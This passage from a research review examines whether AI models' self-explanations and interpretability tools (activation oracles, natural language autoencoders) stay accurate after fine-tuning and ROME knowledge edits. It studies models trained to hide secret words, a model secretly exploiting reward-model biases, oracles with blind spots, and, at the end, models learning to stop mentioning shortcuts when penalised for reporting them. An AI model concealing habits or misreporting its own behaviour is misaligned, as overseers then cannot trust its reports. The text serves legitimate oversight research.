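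- **Hidden instructions.** The activations come from a conversation in which the assistant has been told, for example, to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about its behaviour.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, drawn from seven existing datasets.
- **Context prediction.** The oracle receives the activations for up to 20 tokens and writes up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them.

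All the correct answers come from a text or an instruction, and none describes something a model learned in fine-tuning. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Secrets learned in fine-tuning

The main tests used models that another team had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B play Taboo, each giving hints about its own secret word without saying it. The word isn't in the prompt or the fine-tuning data. The researchers asked each model for its word, passed the model's activations to the oracle, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

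On a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows coded instructions and conceals them, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%, but simple prompting tricks worked better than either. On a third task, identifying the gender a model assumes its user to be, the oracle beat both kinds of method. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for the Taboo and gender models, which should weaken the constant shift that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

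The researchers also taught models six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as a favourite food. The oracles were given only the activations for "My name is" followed by a name. Oracles for the three open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The open models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of the facts the models could state. But the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so they may not have stored the facts robustly.

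These scores show whether an oracle can read something new, but not whether it sometimes describes the earlier model, because the earlier model had no secret word and knew nothing about the invented people. An oracle could answer from its own weights, which keep most of the original model's knowledge. To test for this, researchers could teach a model one set of facts, train an oracle on that model, and then replace the model's facts with new ones.

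For the last main task, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt. They tested six fine-tuned models, made by training Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An AI agent read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning had taught. Its guesses received an average grade of 2 out of 5, the same as when it used the activation difference lens, Minder and colleagues' method for describing the effects of fine-tuning in words. The oracle needed no trial runs for tuning, compared with about 100 per task for the lens.

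A grade of 2 means the agent identified the topic. Higher grades require noticing that the model is misaligned, and only one of the six models gave harmful answers outside its topic. The formula for inserting activations also discards the length of the difference, so the oracle cannot tell a large change from a small one.

### What varied training data suggests

Karvonen and colleagues added the three kinds of training data one at a time. The full mixture gave the best score in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. It also contained the most examples, so they repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples in each mixture. Devoting 60% of the examples to context prediction improved most scores, even though it left fewer question-answering examples.

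None of the added data came from a fine-tuned model, so the oracle cannot have learned anything about updates from it. A more likely explanation is that the oracle learned to describe a wider range of activations, and that fine-tuned models mostly reuse activations of those kinds. Galichin and colleagues found that chat training largely gives old features new triggers, which fits this explanation. An oracle that recognises the feature for "moon" in ordinary text might also recognise it in a model that is hiding the word.

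The evidence for this is indirect, because varied data could simply make an oracle better at answering questions about any activations, including the original model's. Varied data was also not always necessary. Oracles trained only on hidden instructions roughly matched the best earlier internal methods on the three secret-keeping tasks, and Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered facts about the invented people equally well with every training mixture.

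More recently, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) changed the training in four ways, including training on text that the model had written itself, but describes the gains in capability as marginal. It names invented details and vagueness as the main problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answers also give no indication of how certain they are. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the oracles, warns that an oracle may draw conclusions that the model did not. For example, a model might have noticed several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and the oracle might draw that conclusion itself.

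### Oracles trained on a model that already has the habit

In all these tests, the original model did not have the secret or the habit. A developer may not have such a model, because some habits emerge in pretraining or develop gradually over several stages. Two studies posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 trained oracles on models that already had what the oracles were supposed to find.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues used variants of OLMo-2-1B from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). Seven variants prefer Italian food and seven are fixated on military submarines, each produced by a different training method. They trained one oracle on an Italian-food variant, one on a submarine variant and one on a model with neither habit. They collected activations on prompts unrelated to either habit, then had a language model try to identify the habit from each oracle's descriptions.

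Each oracle trained on a model with a habit was consistently worse than the other two oracles at detecting that habit, even in variants made by other methods. It detected the other habit about as well as the ordinary oracle did. Fornasiere and colleagues report these scores only as bar charts. They found the same pattern with the Taboo versions of Gemma-2-9B, where oracles trained on one Taboo model also tended to do worse on the others. Introspection adapters have a similar weakness with habits their starting model already had.

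For the second study, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, researchers made 20 Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B using five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). Half were cooperative and gave hints, and half were strict and refused. Half of each group was trained only on Taboo data, and the other half on equal amounts of Taboo data and ordinary chat. For each type of prompt, the researchers collected activations from about 300 replies per model and asked an oracle for the secret word.

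The table shows how often the oracles named the cooperative models' secret words, averaged over the five words. Each cell gives the scores of oracles trained on the original model, on models with a different secret word, and on a model with the same word.

| Prompt | Taboo data only: original / different / same | Half ordinary chat: original / different / same |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a hint | 94% / 71% / 35% | 78% / 73% / 66% |
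| Presses for the word | 74% / 50% / 18% | 40% / 36% / 30% |
| Says to think of the word silently | 82% / 51% / 18% | 48% / 41% / 32% |
| Asks for a hint, with a fixed neutral reply | 68% / 4% / 0% | 84% / 33% / 15% |
| Asks something unrelated | 0% / 0% / 0% | not reported |

The paper's main comparison of 94%, 71% and 35% uses the hint prompts after training on Taboo data alone. Mixing in ordinary chat shrinks the gap between the last two figures from 36 points to 7. For strict models trained on Taboo data alone, the gap is only about 2 points. Real post-training covers many topics, so the blind spot may be milder there than the main comparison suggests.

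In the row with fixed replies, the researchers made the model answer with a stock phrase such as "I understand", so the oracle could not infer the word from hints in the reply. Oracles trained on a model with a different word almost always failed on models trained only on Taboo data. Training on any Taboo model therefore seems to have made the oracles worse at reading Taboo secrets in general, and most of the damage in this condition was not specific to one word.

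### Failing to read or learning not to say

The oracle trained on the original model could name the word from the same activations, so they contained the information. The researchers also trained probes on the failing oracles' own activations. On hint prompts, probes near the output identified the secret word about 93% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the probes were trained and tested on the same fine-tuned models, so they may have learned to recognise each model instead of its word. On unrelated prompts, probes were right 60–70% of the time, even though no oracle named any of the words.

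In a better test, the researchers switched off part of the oracle by removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 of the 36. On 20 hint replies per word, this raised the average probability of the correct word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag" it rose from 25% to about 73%, close to the 76% that the oracle trained on the original model gave it. The other words recovered less fully, but the result shows that usable information entered the oracle and that its middle layers diverted it before it reached the output.

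The researchers also tested a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the original model gave "leaf" a probability of 6% and "moon" 32%. The "leaf" oracle lowered "leaf" to 1% but "moon" only to 24%, while the "moon" oracle lowered "moon" to 14% and left "leaf" at about 7%. The blind spot therefore depends on what the oracle was trained on.

So the oracle does read the word, at least partly, and has learned not to output it. It did not necessarily get this behavior from the Taboo model. The paper's main text describes each oracle as a copy of the model it reads, but according to the appendices, the researchers trained every adapter on the original Qwen3-8B. If the appendices are right, nobody had trained these oracles to keep a word secret.

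Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a simpler cause. In their account, an activation from a model with a habit is roughly a sum of three parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + q(x) + \delta(x)$$

where μ is the model's average activation, *q* is the habit's contribution and δ is what is specific to the prompt *x*. The correct answers in oracle training depend only on δ. If *q* is present in every training example and never helps with an answer, the oracle learns to ignore it, just as it learns to ignore μ. An oracle trained on the original model never encounters *q* in training, so it has no reason to ignore it later.

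They offer this as an intuition, but it fits the other results. Mixing in ordinary chat should make *q* weaker on ordinary text, which would explain the smaller blind spot. But their oracles started from the altered models' weights, so they might also have inherited the behavior. Training an oracle with altered weights on the original model's activations would separate the two causes.

Developers should keep an oracle from the earliest available version of the model, although later training may change the activations so much that the old oracle cannot read them.

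### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. The first, called the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and the second, called the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so the method needs no labels beyond an initial stage that uses summaries written by Claude.

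The Anthropic team says its autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but that it did not study this carefully. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with the four autoencoders the team had released for open models. They applied each one, unchanged, to 20 Taboo versions of its model and measured the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than using the average activation. The table shows how this fraction changed from the original model to the Taboo versions.

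| Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts asking for the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

Light fine-tuning did little harm to reconstruction quality except in Llama. Llama's reconstructions had been better to begin with, and even after the drop they were about as good as those for the original Qwen. But the old autoencoder was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, because continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens had changed the model so much.

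Even when the reconstruction is good, the description may not mention what fine-tuning changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore subtracted the original model's activations from each Taboo model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the models, the descriptions included the secret word, even though the prompts were unrelated to it. The signal was clearest at the tokens before the user's message, which are the same for every prompt.

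Oracles in both LessWrong studies had failed to name any secret word on unrelated prompts. Subtracting the original model may explain the autoencoder's better results, but the autoencoder test was also more lenient, because it counted a success if any of four descriptions contained the word. "Book" and "song" came up for almost every model, whatever its secret word was.

The researchers also repeated the task of identifying harmful fine-tuning, using three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The average grades out of 5 were 3.55 for the activation difference lens, 3.18 for an activation oracle, 2.67 for the autoencoder and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. Three models are too few for a firm ranking. The oracle did best on financial advice, with 4.73, but scored only 2.00 on medical advice.

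Autoencoders may be less prone to the blind spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits known reward-model biases, starting from the altered model's own weights. Its descriptions still mentioned reward-model bias, sometimes even on general prompts. This may be because a habit's contribution to the activations varies from prompt to prompt, so mentioning it improves the reconstruction, while mentioning it has no such benefit for an oracle. But they tested only one such model, and autoencoders trained on a later layer described particular biases without mentioning the motive behind them.

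*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, presented at ICML 2026, uses a much smaller adapter, with a few thousand parameters. The adapter feeds activations back into the model that produced them, and the model describes them. The conference summary mentions no test on a later or fine-tuned version of the model. Such a test would differ from those on oracles because the updated model would interpret its own activations, and only the adapter would be out of date.

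## Self-explanation after knowledge editing

A knowledge edit targets one chosen answer, so a tester knows in advance which explanation should change and how. After fine-tuning, which changes many answers at once, the tester has to search for the changes. If edits worked as intended, they would be a very clean test of whether explanations match the current model, but an edit often changes the answer to one question and not to closely related ones.

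### How an edit writes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, and then restored one activation at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

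ROME treats one weight matrix *W* in such a block as a lookup table. The input vector, or key, identifies a subject, and the output vector, or value, carries what the model knows about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

1. ROME computes the tower's key $k_*$ by averaging the block's activations over about 50 random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower".
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a".
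3. It changes the matrix so that the key now retrieves the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the tower's key and close to 0 for keys unlike it, so the edit has little effect on unrelated subjects. But a prompt that describes the tower without naming it produces a different key and may retrieve little of the new value.

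The edit also works in only one direction. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, attribute this to ordinary language models reading from left to right, which ties the stored fact to the subject's name. They edited diffusion models, which read in both directions, and wrote the fact from both ends. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22% to 63% in one such model, while published editors for ordinary models gain less than three points.

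### How far an edit reaches

Researchers usually check whether the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit (efficacy), whether it gives that answer to paraphrases of the prompt, and whether its answers about unrelated subjects stay the same. ROME does well on all three. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 100%, 95–99% and 83–85% for ROME on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

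These measures leave out the facts that follow from the edited one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such facts, along with some that should stay the same. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also identify that person as a sibling of "the founder of Paisley Park Records". They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand, but average accuracy was still only 38–66%. On questions whose answers follow from the edit by simple logic, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, about which a model has more connected facts to update.

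In a sample of 200 ROME failures on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%. It avoided answering in 45% and wrote something wrong or unrelated in the other 34.5%.

Questions that require chaining facts together are harder still. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) edited facts such as who the British Prime Minister is, then asked questions that depend on them, such as who the Prime Minister is married to. GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly before editing. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions, even though one correct reply to any of three phrasings counted as a success. Letting the model reason in writing raised this to 19.9%, perhaps because it then wrote out the edited subject's name, which triggered the edit.

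### Old facts that come back

An edited model can also return to the old answer on the very question the edit targeted, which Xie and colleagues call superficial editing. They put one of three texts before the edited prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
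| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT (edits several layers at once) | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit (limits interference with other facts) | 73% | 68% | 35% |

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer. The rates overstate the problem for edits in general, because the researchers built the dataset from cases where the old answer had returned. Their analysis of the model's internals is more informative. The added text weakened the new fact in the early layers, and certain attention heads in later layers then reintroduced the old one. The edit evidently left another copy of the old fact in place.

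A list of possible answers can have a similar effect. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts in the same Llama model and asked it to choose between the old and new answers "based on your own memories". It chose the new answer 79% of the time after editing with AlphaEdit, 42% with RLEdit and 37% with UltraEdit, compared with 34% for the unedited model. When they added a passage supporting the old answer, AlphaEdit's figure fell to about 6%.

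These results matter for self-explanation because a request for an explanation often mentions the old answer, as in "Why Rome and not Paris?" Mentioning Paris can make the edited model revert to it.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* tested the Eiffel Tower edit, mostly on GPT-2. The last column of the table combines examples from the post with predictions based on the studies above.

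| Question | Before the edit | If the edit were complete | After a ROME edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| Which country is it in? | France | Italy | Italy, France or no clear answer |
| What are the sights of Rome? | The Colosseum | The Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower | The Colosseum |
| Is there a famous tower in Paris? | The Eiffel Tower | Not the Eiffel Tower | Often still the Eiffel Tower |

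If the model has just written "Rome", it may well say Italy, since that needs only ordinary knowledge about Rome. It is more likely to get a direct question about the country wrong, because it has to combine the edited fact with another one before it writes anything.

Suppose someone asks the edited model why it said the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and it replies, "Because Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris." The explanation relies on the old location, although the answer gave the new one. It still reflects the current model, which holds both sets of facts. The edit changed only what the tower's name retrieves in answer to questions about location, and left the model's knowledge of Eiffel, the fair and Paris intact. The mismatch could therefore be mistaken for a sign that the model's explanation skill is frozen.

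Two follow-up checks can help separate the possibilities. First, the tester can ask about the cited facts in ordinary questions, such as where Eiffel's company built its tower for the fair. If the model says Paris, the edit is incomplete. Second, the tester can repeat the wording of the explanation request but ask only for the tower's location. If the model now says Paris, the wording triggers the old fact. A frozen skill is the likelier diagnosis only if the model says Rome in both checks and still claims that it would answer Paris.

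Even a fluent explanation that cites Rome throughout would not give the real cause, which is that someone changed a weight matrix, and the model cannot discover that change by simulating itself.

### Edits that later training removes

When a model is fine-tuned after editing, edited facts survive less well than facts from pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in Llama3-8B, one at a time, and then fine-tuned the model on instruction data from which they had removed related text. Only 37% of edits made with the ROME method survived, compared with 82% of the pretraining facts they tested. The model had already lost about a fifth of these during editing, so fine-tuning caused little further loss. The editing method matters a great deal, since 81.5% of edits made with another method, MALMEN, survived.

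*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) found similar losses across 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of edits by an average of 38%, and LoRA by 29%. The losses varied widely between models, with full fine-tuning reducing the success rate by about 5% on GPT-J and 74% on Llama 2.

The two studies conflict on whether freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning protects an edit. Wen and Zhang preserved edits in GPT-2 XL by fine-tuning only layers far from the edited one. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer. The studies used different models, editing methods and data, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

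When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model rarely returns to the old fact. In one of Wen and Zhang's examples, GPT-2 XL originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft". After the edit, it gave "Apple" a probability of 99%. After fine-tuning on unrelated web text, its most likely completion was "Intel", at 25%.

This drift could help test explanations, because each version of the model gives a different answer. If someone had trained the original model to predict its own answers, a later prediction of "Microsoft" would match the original model, "Apple" the edited one, and "Intel" the current one. A single question could then show which version the prediction describes, though the test would need cases where the final answer is firmer than it is here.

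### An experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained a model to explain itself and then edited a fact, or to have asked edited models whether they had been edited. In the closest study, *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues told models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer according to what they actually believed. This tests how firmly a model holds a planted fact, but doesn't require the model to identify the fact or report the change.

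A first experiment could use the hint task from Guo and colleagues, because Karvonen and colleagues know of no case where training in this kind of self-report has carried over to an entirely new setting. Suppose a question asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in, with the options A for Paris, B for Rome, C for Berlin and D for Madrid, and the prompt includes "Hint: C". A model that follows the hint answers C. The correct explanation is that its answer would change to A without the hint. After an edit that changes the tower's city from Paris to Rome, the correct explanation is that its answer would change to B.

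1. Train Qwen3-8B on the hint task, updating all the weights and penalising changes in behaviour. Leave out several hundred facts that the model knows well.
2. On those facts, keep the questions where the model follows the hint and explains this correctly.
3. Edit one fact, run the model with and without the hint, and ask for the explanation. Then restore the saved weights and move on to the next fact.
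4. Keep the edits that hold when the old answer is among the options, and score the changed cases against both versions.

Editing one fact at a time matters because damage from edits accumulates. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that most editing methods preserved Llama2-7B's general abilities only up to about 20 successive edits. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested returned empty strings or random characters.

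The fourth step prevents correct explanations from being marked wrong. Suppose 200 edits succeed on the plain prompt, but the old fact returns in 80 of them once the options are listed. A model that perfectly predicts its own multiple-choice answers would name the new answer 120 times and the old one 80 times. If we scored it against the plain prompt, its follow rate would be only 60%, even though every explanation was correct.

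Three controls would help interpret the result. A sham edit uses the same procedure to write in the answer that the model already gives, so the weights change but the correct explanation doesn't. If explanations get worse after sham edits, editing has damaged the model's ability to explain itself. Explanations of unrelated questions are a second check for this damage. An outside model with the same explanation training but no edit, such as the Llama explainer that Li and colleagues compared with Qwen, would show how often the new answer appears by chance.

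The tester should also repeat the experiment with a deeper edit. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false fact as true, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The models usually kept the planted belief when challenged and used it in related tasks, while facts planted with AlphaEdit did poorly on both. If explanations followed these deeper edits but not ROME's, ROME would be the likely cause of the failure. The planted facts would have to be plausible, because beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile even with this method.

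Success on the hint task would still be modest evidence, since the explanation request names the tower and the model may retrieve "Rome" directly from the name. A harder test is to ask the model whether its answer would change if the prompt described the tower instead of naming it. The correct reply is no before the edit and yes after a ROME edit that depends on the name, because the answer would then change back to Paris. The model can't get this right just by retrieving the edited fact. However, it would first need explanation training on similar changes of wording.

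Asking a model whether it has been edited requires different controls, because models tend to say yes when asked whether they have detected tampering (*Sleight of Word Benchmark*, 2026). A yes therefore means little by itself, even though information about the edit is available in principle. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers that reliably detected edited facts from a model's activations and output probabilities, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identified the edited layer and the type of fact from the traces that ROME's update left in the weights.

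A better test would be to show the model ten of its own answers and ask which one an edit had changed. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A high score could still come from general knowledge, since any capable model would notice that an answer placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome is wrong. The test should therefore include an outside model that sees the same ten answers. The results would suggest that the edited model had detected the change in itself only if it scored higher than the outside model.

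## Checking self-explanations through successive training runs

After several updates, a model's explanation might be true of the model that supplied the labels, of an intermediate version, or only of the current one. To find out which, a team has to repeat the same test after each training run and save every version's answers.

### The retest

Before the first update, the team sets aside a test set and keeps it out of all training data. For the hint task, 1,000 randomly chosen questions is a reasonable size. The team saves the prompts, the model's answers and explanations, the scoring program and the judge model, because a change in the scoring can look like a change in the model. It also keeps the weights of each version. After every run, it takes these steps:

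1. Run the current model on each question with and without the cue, and compare its answers with those of the previous version and of the model that supplied the labels.
2. Ask for the explanations in the usual format and score them against all three versions.
3. Calculate accuracy on the unchanged cases and the follow rate on the changed ones.
4. If there are fewer than about 100 changed cases, add questions about behaviour that the update probably altered, and use them only for the follow rate.
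5. Decide whether to trust the explanations, retrain them or set them aside.

Comparing a model with its previous version shows which training run caused a change, but a team that made only this comparison could see five small changes in a row and miss how much they add up to. Comparing the model with the version the labels came from shows how out of date the labels are.

Each question takes three short replies, so a full retest takes about 3,000 replies. Guo and colleagues needed a few hours for their evaluations, and most of their training runs took less than eight hours on at most two H200 GPUs. Retraining a model of that size takes few resources if the labels are easy to produce, but many more if each label requires a long investigation.

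The team should choose its pass marks before it sees the results, as Duan did for probes. For example, it might require that accuracy on unchanged cases fall by no more than five points and that the whole confidence interval for the follow rate lie above 50%.

| Unchanged cases | Changed cases | Likely diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as before | Mostly fit the current model | Skill follows the model | Keep using the explanations |
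| As accurate as before | Mostly fit an earlier version | Skill is frozen | Make new labels from the current model and retrain |
| Less accurate | Mostly fit no version | Skill is damaged or lost | Rule out a format problem, then retrain |
| As accurate as before | Too few to judge | Unknown | Rely on explanations only where behaviour is unchanged |

Explanation training also changes behaviour, so the team should repeat the whole test after retraining a model. Retraining won't help if the behaviour has almost stopped varying, or if a classifier that sees only the question predicts the behaviour equally well. In those cases, the team should set the explanations aside and measure the behaviour directly.

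The accuracy needed depends on the use. A follow rate of 76% is high enough for choosing which behaviours to test first, since a false lead adds only one more test, but too low to justify releasing a model based on its own report that it no longer follows hints.

The team should also measure accuracy separately for whichever reply prompts an investigation, such as "would change", because a small drop in overall accuracy could hide a large drop for that reply. Duan found a similar pattern in tests of harmfulness probes. The probes' AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but when he set them to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

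### Which updates call for a retest

Duan recommends rechecking probes after any update that adapts the weights, but only spot-checking them after quantization, because fine-tuning often made his probes stale and quantization rarely did. This is a sensible default for self-explanations too, though the spot check matters more for them because Wang and colleagues found moderate declines in self-explanations after quantization. If a spot check of 100 or 200 questions shows a clear drop, the team should run the full test.

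Adding even a small adapter should trigger the full test. The test doesn't need to be repeated after the adapter is merged into the weights, because merging made no reliable difference to the probes. An adapter trained on a quantized model needs its own test, since that combination did the most damage.

Duan's main figures may understate the risk for explanations, because they come from probes applied to the prompt, while self-explanations usually concern the model's response. In a smaller check of 12 combinations, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes applied to responses, compared with 0.030 for probes applied to prompts.

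The team should run the full test after reinforcement learning, because it can change nearly every answer on a task, as it did for Turpin and colleagues. After a knowledge edit, the team should add questions about the edited fact and about facts that depend on it. A new system prompt does not change the weights but may change the answers, so the team has to collect the model's answers again before scoring anything.

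A team that can't retest every explanation task at once can start with those most likely to have failed. When Duan ordered his checks by predicted damage, the riskiest 30% caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler orderings did. He describes the ordering as a way to prioritize measurements, not replace them. A team could roughly rank self-explanation tasks by which ones failed after earlier updates.

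### How small changes add up

If each run leaves 92% of the still-true labels true, and false labels never become true again, then 72% (0.92⁴) of the original labels are true after four runs and 66% after five.

The table shows how this affects current-model match. It assumes that explanations are correct on 90% of unchanged cases throughout. On changed cases, it assumes they are correct 65% of the time if the skill follows the model and 10% if the skill is frozen, as in the earlier worked examples.

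| Runs | Labels still true | Current-model match, skill follows | Current-model match, skill frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 85% | 86% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 84% | 72% |
| 4 | 72% | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 66% | 81% | 63% |

After one run, the two models are only about four points apart, a gap that a test with a few hundred questions could easily miss. After five runs, they are 19 points apart. A team that tested only after the first update might therefore conclude that a frozen skill was working well.

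Real changes in behaviour can cancel out over successive runs. When the only possible labels are "would change" and "would not change", a second change in behaviour makes an old label true again. If a random 8% of labels flip in each run, about 75% of the original labels would be true after four runs and 71% after five. Changes may also keep affecting the same questions. If they all fall within one fifth of the test set, at least 80% of the labels stay true, however many runs there are.

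These figures are close to the 70% share of correct labels that Guo and colleagues needed for coupling in one experiment. That threshold comes from one model on one task at an unusually high learning rate, and the results with Llama's labels and with low-rank adapters did not fit it, so it is weak support for a general rule such as replacing the labels after every fourth run.

The threshold also concerns labels used in training, so it matters if the team plans to mix its old explanation examples into the next run. It is little help in judging a model whose explanation training has ended. Even if the team reuses the old examples, labels that are 72% true when the run starts may be only 66% true when it finishes.

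An estimate near 70% is therefore a good reason to measure the share of true labels directly. The team can rerun the labelling experiment on 300 randomly chosen training examples to estimate that share to within about five percentage points. It can then briefly train two copies of the model, one on the old labels and one on fresh ones, and compare their explanations on the test set. If the copy trained on the old labels does about as well, the team can delay replacing them.

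### Keeping the old explainer or building a new one

When the skill is in the model's own weights and the labels describe the effect of a cue, rebuilding has no obvious drawback beyond the resources it takes. If removing the hint would change the model's answer to B, then B is the correct label, whether the model began following hints recently or in pretraining.

The choice is harder for introspection adapters and activation oracles, which are separate from the model they help to explain. An explainer built on an earlier model may become outdated as the model changes. One built on the current model starts up to date but may fail to report habits the model already has. Shenoy and colleagues found that introspection adapters' correct reports fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10% when the model had the habit before adapter training. Activation oracles can have a similar problem.

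A stale explainer is easier to detect than one with a blind spot. The team can fine-tune a disposable copy of the current model to have a harmless habit, such as mentioning tidal pools, and confirm that the copy has learned it. If the old explainer can't report the habit, it has probably gone stale. The new explainer will usually pass this test even if it misses everything the model learned earlier, because the planted habit is new. The team can find that blind spot only by testing the new explainer on habits they already know the model had, or by comparing it with the old explainer.

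The lower reporting rate also makes older habits much harder to confirm. Suppose either adapter would falsely report a certain habit in 5% of answers from a model that doesn't have it. The team would need about 60 answers from the model and 60 from a comparison model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true reporting rate of 22% from this background at the usual 5% significance level. For a true rate of 8%, it would need about 1,000 from each. The real numbers would be higher because rewordings of the same question don't give independent answers.

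Because an introspection adapter takes a lot of work to build but little to apply, the team should keep using the first one as long as it passes the planted-habit test. It should build a new one when the first starts to fail, or after a major stage of training that changes much of the model. It should then run both on every later version.

| Old explainer | New explainer | Likely reason | Next step |
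|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a habit | Reports it too | The habit is real and probably recent | Test the behaviour |
| Reports a habit | Does not | The habit predates the new explainer, or the old one invented it | Test the behaviour in the current and earlier versions |
| Does not | Reports a habit | The old explainer is stale, or the new one invented the habit | Test the behaviour, and repeat the planted-habit test |
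| Does not | Does not | The habit is absent, or both missed it | Keep testing behaviour directly |

Agreement between the two introspection adapters is weaker evidence than it looks if the team trained both on the same list of planted habits. Such adapters tend to report habits from their training data that the model doesn't have, so both could falsely report the same one.

The second row of the table is the main reason to keep both adapters. Suppose a model learned to flatter its users in March, and the team built a new adapter in April. In June, the January adapter might produce reports of flattery in 20 of 100 answers and the April adapter in 7. A team with only the April adapter could mistake the 7 for background noise. With both, it has a reason to test the June model for flattery and to run the same test on the January version to see whether the habit is new.

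The team can reduce the need for both by mentioning known older habits in the training labels when it builds a new adapter, but this can't help with habits that nobody has found yet.

The team can also try to repair an old explainer that reads activations, using the kind of map Duan used to repair stale probes. Duan recommends trying this before retraining with new labels. This repair is riskier for an oracle used to detect changes, because a map that makes the new activations resemble the old ones might remove the evidence of a new habit. The planted-habit test would show whether this had happened.

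If the team moves to a different base model, it needs a new adapter. It can still give the old and new models the same behavioural tests to check for habits that the new explainer might miss.

### Training that acts on the reports

Retraining on correct labels works only if nothing else in training rewards incorrect explanations. If a grader penalises a model for reporting that it used a shortcut, the model can learn to avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or, perhaps more easily, by no longer mentioning it.

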